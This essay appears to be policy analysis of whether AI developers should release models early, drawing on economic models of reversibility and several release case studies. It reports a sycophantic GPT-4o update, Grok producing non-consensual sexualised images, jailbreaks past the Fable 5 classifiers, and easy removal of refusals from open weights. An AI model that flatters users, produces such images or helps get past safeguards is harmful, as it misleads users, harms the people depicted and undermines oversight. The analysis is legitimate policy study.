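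Suppose a developer is considering a release that would last two years. There is an 80% chance that the release is harmless, in which case society gains 10 units each year, and a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case society loses 30 units each year. At the end of the first year, everyone learns which it is, whether or not the developer has released the model, perhaps because a long series of laboratory tests has finished.

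Without that knowledge, one period of release has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The developer's options then compare as follows:

- Release now, with the power to withdraw. The first period is worth 2. In the second, the developer keeps a harmless model running and withdraws a harmful one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The total is 10.
- Wait. The first period is worth nothing. In the second, the developer releases the model only if it is harmless, which is worth 8. The total is 8.
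- Release now, with no power to withdraw. The second period is the same gamble as the first, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

An analyst who ignored learning would value waiting at 2, as the same gamble taken one period later, and would prefer irreversible release at 4. Counting what the developer learns raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8, and the difference of 6 is the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information is only 4, because the best choice is worth 4 with no prospect of learning and 8 with it.

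Reversible release beats waiting by 2, the expected gain from the first period. It is the better choice whenever that gain is positive, which with these payoffs means the chance of harm is below 25%. Irreversible release beats waiting only if the chance of harm is below one in seven, or about 14%. At 20%, the developer should therefore release the model if the release can be reversed and wait if it can't, even though the model and its dangers are the same in both cases.

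The ranking changes if only use can reveal the truth. Nobody then learns anything by waiting, and the developer faces the same gamble with one period left, which is worth 2. The developer could instead run a contained trial at a tenth of the scale. This yields a tenth of the first period's expected value, or 0.2, and then 8 in the second period, because the developer knows what to do by then, for a total of 8.2.

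| Choice | Value if time reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Contained trial, then decide | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 2 |
| Release now, no withdrawal possible | 4 | 4 |

The trial does well because it puts 3 units at risk instead of 30 and still reveals whether the model is harmful. It would be worth 7.6 even if nobody could undo its effects. But a real trial may miss the harm. A trial that catches a harmful model with probability q is worth 2.2 + 6q, so it beats irreversible release only if q is above 0.3.

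Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD points out that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. A patient who dies during the delay, for example, gains nothing from a later release. If one period of waiting caused a permanent loss of more than 4 units, even irreversible release would be better than waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. For example, people in a town with no doctor this year may not think that twice as much medical help next year makes up for it.

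### Three economic models of AI

Economists have since applied this reasoning to AI, with conflicting results.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

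Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. In a numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

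Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Second, when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. But if the damage is small compared with the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The 40-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear, so it is not a forecast for chatbots. If a disaster took two years on average to appear, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 years. If harms appear within weeks, gradual adoption could be quick.

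Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a technology too early when they pay for only part of the damage it causes, and that more dangerous sectors may adopt it before safer ones. For example, a social media platform would be among the first to adopt if it could profit from disinformation, even if that disinformation were disastrous for democracy. They suggest taxing use of the technology more heavily in the more dangerous sectors, or keeping it out of those sectors until it has proved fairly safe. The developer of a hosted model could give safer industries access first, but nobody could enforce that order once the weights were published.

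*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers a developer who can test an AI model on a small group before releasing it widely. In the main version of the analysis, testing on even a tiny group yields useful information, and the developer can withdraw a model completely after release. Under these assumptions, a small test is always better than no release, because it has almost no downside and can only improve the later decision.

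The developer and society disagree about when to test because the developer bears little of the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 households, and each person who uses a model gains 10 units but harms every household by 0.05 units, perhaps by filling inboxes with convincing spam. Each user then causes about 50 units of harm for 10 units of benefit, so society should test the model before any general release. But the developer can charge each user up to 10 units and suffers only 0.05 units of the harm, so it releases immediately. In this example, both would favour immediate release if the harm to each household were below about 0.01 units, and a test if it were above 10. Between those figures, the developer releases too soon. After a test, it also keeps selling some models that it should withdraw.

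Guerreiro and colleagues want a regulator to decide whether a developer must test a model and whether the developer may then release it, much as regulators do with medicines. They doubt that making developers pay for harm would be enough, partly because the law usually caps what a company can lose. They acknowledge that, even under their proposal, developers may still build riskier models than society would choose.

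Testing can also justify more ambition. In one of their numerical examples, a society that had to release a model to everyone immediately would choose an innovation level of 0.16. If it could test first, it would choose 10.7, because it could discard a model that turned out badly. People who want faster progress therefore have a reason to support testing.

This advice depends on small tests being informative. In an extension, Guerreiro and colleagues let the chance of learning anything grow with the size of the test. If small tests rarely reveal anything, the developer's best choice is either to run the largest useful test, which may include the whole population, or not to test or release the model at all.

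Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where society can learn about a technology's harms only through real use. He assumes that the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of society that has adopted it, so a trial on a tenth of society would have a one-in-ten chance of detecting the harm. In the worked example, this assumption would cut the value of the contained trial from 8.2 to 2.8.

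If adoption is reversible, Gans finds that society should adopt fully or not at all. Full adoption can be right even when the first period is a bad bet, because the information is worth the expected loss. The release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where b is the benefit in each period, d is the damage before subtracting that benefit, and δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula implies a plus.) In the worked example, b is 10, d is 40 and δ is 1, which gives a limit of 40%. If time alone revealed the truth, the limit would be 25%. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes the argument for precaution as "turned on its head".

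When adoption is irreversible, Gans also favours caution, though less of it than the other economists. With the example's 20% chance of harm, his formula gives the highest payoff, about 4.7, when two-thirds of society adopts in the first period, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. He also finds that a pessimist, who would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn, may want to try a little of it. With these payoffs, that happens only if the chance of harm is between 25% and about 29%, so this finding is a weak argument for irreversible releases.

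| Economists | How society learns | Can it go back? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Some sectors can't | Adopt gradually, safest sectors first |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A small group tries the model | Yes | Test first when the harm to others is uncertain, then let a regulator decide |
| Gans | More use makes detection more likely | Considers both cases | Adopt fully if reversible and not too risky, partly if irreversible |

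Much of the economists' disagreement comes from their different views of how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early adoption might help people learn. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. He thinks it works badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

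The right assumption therefore depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model discovers security flaws, as OpenAI did with Astra, so waiting for the results has some value. But no laboratory test can show what happens to homework when every pupil has a chatbot, and a trial in one school would show only part of it. The trial wouldn't show how universities and employers would respond once they stopped trusting school essays altogether. The case for early release is stronger for harms like this, provided that society can still change course.

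For rare failures, the number of people in a trial matters more than their share of society. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, and three million have about a 95% chance. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can reach three million conversations with a small fraction of them. Assuming that a trial on a tenth of society has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm therefore understates the chance of catching failures like these, though it may overstate the chance of catching effects that appear only once almost everyone uses the technology.

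Gans gives milder policy advice than his result for reversible adoption might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause in development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend something close to this. None of the three models includes a rival that might publish an open AI model while a careful developer waits.

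### What a developer can undo

In practice, withdrawing a harmful model usually removes only some of the harm. In the worked example, let s be the share of the second period's harm that remains after withdrawal. Releasing now is then worth 10 − 6s and waiting for test results is worth 8, so releasing now is better only if s is below a third. On these payoffs, a developer that justifies early release by saying it can withdraw the model should be able to show that withdrawal would remove more than two-thirds of the second period's harm.

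A hosted service can pass this test easily when the fault is recent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users to an alarming degree, praising bad ideas and encouraging people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout, and users didn't have to do anything. A developer can withdraw an entire hosted model in much the same way, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

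OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users. It said afterwards that its standard evaluations had looked good and that these users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. People enjoy flattery, so a test of whether users liked the model was unlikely to reveal this fault, even with many more users. The fault became clear within days of general release. This is evidence for learning through use, although a test designed to measure flattery might have caught the problem before it reached hundreds of millions of people.

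Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately took GPT-4o off ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, although OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

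Both changes were technically easy, but people had used the flattering update for only a few days, whereas some had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year. A service that a developer could easily withdraw in its first week may be very hard to withdraw a year later, so the worked example's reversible release can become irreversible while everyone is still learning. The case is limited evidence because OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one, and it might have resisted the protests if it had thought GPT-4o was dangerous.

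People also come to rely on AI in their work. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools have adopted chatbots, the change may be impossible to reverse even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning. By then, teachers will have redesigned their courses and pupils may never have learned to write an essay unaided. Schools may need years to recover, even though the developer can switch the chatbot off in a minute.

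Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible kind of release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch, and a criminal who benefits from the fault will keep the old one.

Safeguards don't solve this problem. People with a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little more training, at low cost. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards while adapting a model, and standard tests often fail to detect this. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

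The permanence of open weights also protects their users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested could have kept the model. Özcan and colleagues would still allow open release, but propose that developers publish a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks down. This matches the worked example, where an irreversible release is still the better choice if the chance of harm is low enough.

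However a developer releases a model, some effects outlast the release. Withdrawing the model doesn't return money that a fraudster stole with its help, and compensation can replace the money but not a life. Rivals also keep what they have learned. Once a company has shown that a model can do something, other developers know the goal is achievable and can justify spending money on it. If the model was publicly available, they may also have trained their own models on its answers. Even a limited release or a public announcement reveals that the capability exists, so a developer that wants this choice has to make it before disclosing the capability.

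Reversibility depends partly on what people do. Gans calls for institutional and infrastructure reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. For example, a school could keep some handwritten exams, and a hospital could have its staff practise working without the model. A developer could offer a new model for a fixed term, so that customers plan for its end. In the worked example, making an irreversible release reversible raises its value from 4 to 10. The developer could get 8 by waiting for test results, so such measures are worthwhile only if they use up less than 2 of that 10. The measures are worth more if only use can reveal the truth and the developer can't run a small trial, because its best alternative is then worth only 4.

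The measures that make a model easy to withdraw also make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor, so a developer may prefer that its customers remain dependent on it. A regulator could require exit plans for schools and hospitals, which would be much easier to write before they adopt a model than after.

### When no correction is possible

Being able to withdraw a model has limited value even when withdrawal works perfectly, because the developer uses it only after some harm has occurred. If the first-period loss from a harmful model in the worked example is H instead of 30, a reversible release is worth 16 − 0.2H. This is better than waiting only if H is below 40.

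A catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave no second period in which to use what was learned. If that loss counts as a million units and a successful release gains 10 units in the first period, releasing now is better than waiting for an answer only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 100,000. If the loss were ten times larger, the chance would have to be below about one in a million. Developers can't establish probabilities that small by releasing models and watching what happens, because a single catastrophe would end the experiment.

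A lack of early disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Under the assumptions in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to about 19%. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that open models' good record to date is less reassuring because the models are becoming more capable.

Small trials offer less protection against this sort of harm. The contained trial in the worked example was attractive because limiting it to a tenth of the users also limited the damage to a tenth. But if one person could use a model to create a deadly pathogen, a trial with 1,000 strangers might be nearly as dangerous as a general release. The developer would have to choose its testers carefully, control what they could do and protect the weights from theft. It would need similar controls on its own staff and systems, as the attack on Hugging Face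 during OpenAI's internal tests showed.

For these reasons, some official guidance treats catastrophic risk as grounds for stopping. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" when catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them sufficiently. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which quotes this advice, recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk and check them before each major investment. It lists independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release among the ways to reduce risk.

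The word "sufficiently" is very open to interpretation. OpenAI could argue that its release of Astra followed this advice, and a critic who accepts the same rule could reply that the protections were inadequate. A developer can learn from guidance of this kind when to stop, but somebody still has to judge when it may start again.

Economists disagree about whether any amount of growth could justify a risk of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a 2023 model by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether society should use AI in that model depends on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. If there is, even great wealth adds only a limited amount to an already comfortable life, while extinction takes away everything. Acemoglu and Lensman's own calculations leave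 this out by assuming that people are neutral towards risk, so their results are a poor guide to decisions that risk extinction.

Delaying a release can also be catastrophic. A model that adds a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster might remove a three-in-100,000 chance of a different disaster, for example by finding flaws in the software that runs power stations before an enemy does. Holding the model back would then be more dangerous than releasing it, unless a limited release to the engineers who protect power stations would reduce the risk as much.

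Waiting also has to produce knowledge. In the worked example, its value came entirely from what the developer learned between the two periods, so a pause in which nobody runs tests or builds defences has no quasi-option value. If nobody can name a finding that would make the release acceptable, the delay is effectively a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

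## What response has release brought from governments and the public?

Sam Altman argues for early release partly because he expects governments and the public to act once they can see what AI does. He told TIME that OpenAI should "put technology out into the world so people can see it", and that institutions and civil society should then work out what society wants. In 2023 the magazine judged that events had so far proved him right. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, the American and British governments had announced new AI initiatives, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies had announced a plan to coordinate on guardrails.

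Four releases since late 2022 allow a fuller test.

| Release | First notable response | Time between them | What changed | Who bore the harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Italy's order limiting the service, 30 March 2023 | Four months | Privacy notice, age checks and an opt-out within weeks; EU duties on developers from August 2025 | People whose data OpenAI used or leaked |
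| Sora 2, 30 September 2025 | OpenAI's promise of more control for rights holders, 3 October | Three days | Limits on famous characters and on some dead public figures | Rights holders and bereaved families |
| Grok's image editing, late December 2025 | India's order to X, 2 January 2026 | Under two weeks | National blocks, limits on editing, an EU ban from December 2026 | Women and children in the images |
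| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | US export-control directive, 12 June | Three days | Withdrawal for 19 days, a new safeguard, promises to the government | Customers who lost access; no publicly confirmed victims of misuse |

Each release brought a response, but how quickly it came depended largely on whether somebody already had the power to act. Italy's regulator used a 2016 data protection law and the US government used export controls, while the EU needed years to write new rules and bring them into force.

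### ChatGPT

The first national steps were quick but not binding. In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models, and in May the White House called in the heads of the leading companies and the G7 started talks on common principles. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

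Italy went further. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), its data protection authority, the Garante, opened an urgent investigation after wide media coverage of ChatGPT and a breach involving users' conversations. It ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), to have the order lifted, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask users' ages and run a public information campaign. It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

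The Italian order had more effect on OpenAI than the fine that followed it. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system. The company was evidently more worried about losing access to a country than about a fine that might come years later. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European data protection authority had published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations.

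The EU's AI Act is the most important response to ChatGPT, but legislators had started work on it earlier. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) records that Slovenia, while chairing the Council of the EU, had added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft. A critic quoted by New Statesman complained that the article left the work and liability with small businesses that built on a model but could neither see its details nor fix them. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that France proposed putting duties on the model's provider instead on 13 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

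The Council of the EU adopted its position on the AI Act six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the launch to have had much influence. *Council of EU* (2022) describes a text that would apply some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but leave the details to a later measure. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's rapid adoption then caught policymakers off guard and led to significant adjustments, including a separate track for general-purpose AI. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also describes legislators as surprised. Release therefore seems to have strengthened a rule that was already planned.

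EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models take effect* (2025). CEP reports that the European Commission gained the power to supervise and fine developers a year after that. The duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the Commission could issue fines after 44 months. OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 before the duties applied, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

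Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who helped shape these provisions, defends the Act's adaptation to ChatGPT as an achievement in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, but says the real test begins once the Commission has to use its powers. His defence is reasonable if Europe's next problem resembles its last one, but a law that takes 44 months to become enforceable offers little protection against a model that could do serious damage in its first week.

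The public debate changed faster than the law. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ChatGPT's launch as a media event that made the technology's potential "tangible, discussable, and debatable". But politicians don't necessarily join such debates. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They suggest the debate has become more substantive and more concerned with risk, and their preliminary findings indicate that academics lead it while politicians stay relatively quiet.

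### Sora 2 and Grok

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app for sharing clips, on 30 September 2025. At first it expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters used. Users quickly filled the app with cartoon characters and dead celebrities. On 3 October Altman promised rights holders finer control, closer to a system that requires their permission first. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, demanded immediate action. Japan's government also asked OpenAI to respect the country's manga and anime.

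In mid-October OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful videos. It also let representatives of other historical figures ask to have them excluded. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal collapsed. No regulator had ordered the closure, and press reports attributed it mainly to cost and a change of priorities.

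Sora 2 shows that criticism can change a product within days. But the critics who got this response included film studios and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., which had lawyers, or at least access to journalists. OpenAI also didn't need a general release to learn that studios object to the use of their characters without permission. It knew who the studios were and could have asked them before the launch.

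The people harmed by Grok had much less power. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI gave it a video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter found that the tool produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift. Consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate, but no country blocked the tool. In late December X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

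Governments then responded quickly. On 2 January 2026, India ordered X to deal with the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed within days, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. X first restricted image generation in replies so that only paying subscribers could use it. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after X promised further safeguards.

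The EU also amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, a little over 11 months after the flood of images began. This is fast for European legislation, but the ban does not remove images that people have already saved and shared.

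Releasing Grok's editing tool did get society to act, but it harmed the people in the images, most of whom had agreed to nothing beyond posting a photograph. The danger was public knowledge by August, so xAI could have prevented much of the harm by testing the tool for this kind of misuse. What society learned in January does not seem to justify making women and children the test subjects.

### Fable 5

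On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work, much as it had done with Mythos Preview in April. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

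Anthropic had consulted widely before releasing Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government about the release several times and the government didn't object. But no official had formally approved the model.

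On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios. Accounts of Friday's events conflict. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

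Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought this was the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

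The government's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't taken the warning seriously. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. Sacks said officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and sources said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that President Trump had just signed. Officials didn't limit rival models in the same way because they considered them less capable than Mythos.

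There may have been another reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, or how. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks. If officials had good grounds for the suspicion, acting within hours was sensible, and they might have had to keep the evidence secret.

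Anthropic denied the central accusation. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and previously known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company argued that recalling every model with such a weakness would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

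Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. But Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Customers had no good way to tell which account was right, because Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter.

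Both sides compromised to end the standoff. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

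Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

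After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The release thus received something like a regulator's approval, three weeks late. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* welcomed the principle that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but called this version of licensing arbitrary because it involved no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The approval also came from only one government. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and French politicians warned against depending on technology that another country can cut off.

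The release led to new safeguards and closer oversight within three weeks, which is a fair point in favour of releasing first. But Amazon was already one of Anthropic's chosen partners, so its researchers could have tested Fable 5's safeguards before the public got the model. It may also be hard to get the same promises from other developers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to resolve its dispute with the government.

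### Would the rules have come anyway?

Any account of what governments would have done if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private in 2023 is partly a guess. The European drafts suggest that some rules for general-purpose AI would have come without ChatGPT's release, though probably weaker ones. Similarly, Britain's Parliament passed a law in 2025 making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers brought that offence into force only in early 2026, after the Grok scandal. In the Fable 5 case, the president had signed the executive order a week before the release.

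Institutions can also respond to a developer's plans before a release. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. The regulator could do this because it knew about the plan and had the power to stop it. Both conditions can be met before a release, though a developer can prevent the first by keeping its plans secret.

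Release seems to speed up rules already under way and to make officials use powers they already have. None of the four cases shows a release producing a wholly new, binding system of control in less than several years. Before releasing a model, a developer that expects society's response to protect people should therefore check which powers already exist.

### Harms that nobody photographs

Officials responded fastest when a harm was easy to see and had an obvious cause. A woman can show a minister the picture Grok made of her, and a company can show the White House a jailbreak. If a generation of pupils wrote slightly worse because chatbots did their homework, nobody could show the harm in the same way, because it would build up over years and other causes would contribute to it.

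Emotional dependence on chatbots is a partial exception. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, but only after bereaved parents had campaigned over their children's suicides. Legislators acted on this slow harm once it had led to deaths they could discuss one by one. The case for a law would have been much weaker if teenagers had only become lonelier.

The argument for early release is strongest for slow social effects that only use can reveal, but it is weakened because governments are least likely to notice those effects. A developer could help by giving independent researchers access to usage data and by funding long studies that start before a product spreads. Otherwise, release exposes people to the harm and gives society little chance to learn from it.

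Vivid evidence can also cause an excessive response. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government withdrew a widely used product over something that several older models could do. If the government was right, it prevented a real danger. It acted quickly in either case, so speed alone doesn't show that release works.

### Too popular to ban

A product's users can also stop governments from responding. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry describe companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies start in a legal grey area, or break the law, and try to grow "too big to ban" before officials act. They then ask their customers to defend them.

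In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of companies like Uber. Uber added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits it claimed his plan would cause, and urged them to complain to the city. The city dropped the proposal. Uber's popularity delayed a cap until 2018, by which time the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000.

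The AI cases only partly fit this description. There was no ban on chatbots for OpenAI to overturn, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for regulation of some kind. Governments have also interrupted popular products. Italy restricted ChatGPT when it was the most talked-about software in the world, and Washington stopped Fable 5 even though Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

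But these were easy moments to intervene. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Italians lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in its first six months, before many schools and offices had reorganised their work around it. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that a permanent ban after years of use would be much harder.

A product's popularity probably affects the terms of its return more than the decision to suspend it. A regulator that has suspended a popular service faces daily pressure to restore it, and may accept a quick fix instead of investigating the larger problem. Italy's regulator got the age checks and privacy notice it wanted from OpenAI within a month, but the dispute over whether the company had lawfully trained ChatGPT on people's data lasted years and ended, for now, with an annulled fine.

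## Can lawsuits after release replace agreement before it?

People harmed by a model can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator. The prospect of a suit is also meant to make developers take precautions before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm to other people. A developer that must pay for all of that harm will buy the safeguard, while one that pays for none of it has no financial reason to. If liability worked perfectly, the developer would count harm to other people as its own cost, and nobody would need to approve its releases. Those people would still have no say in the release, but they would be compensated if it harmed them.

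### When liability works worse than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a suit, whether it knows more about the risk than a regulator would, and what each system costs to run.

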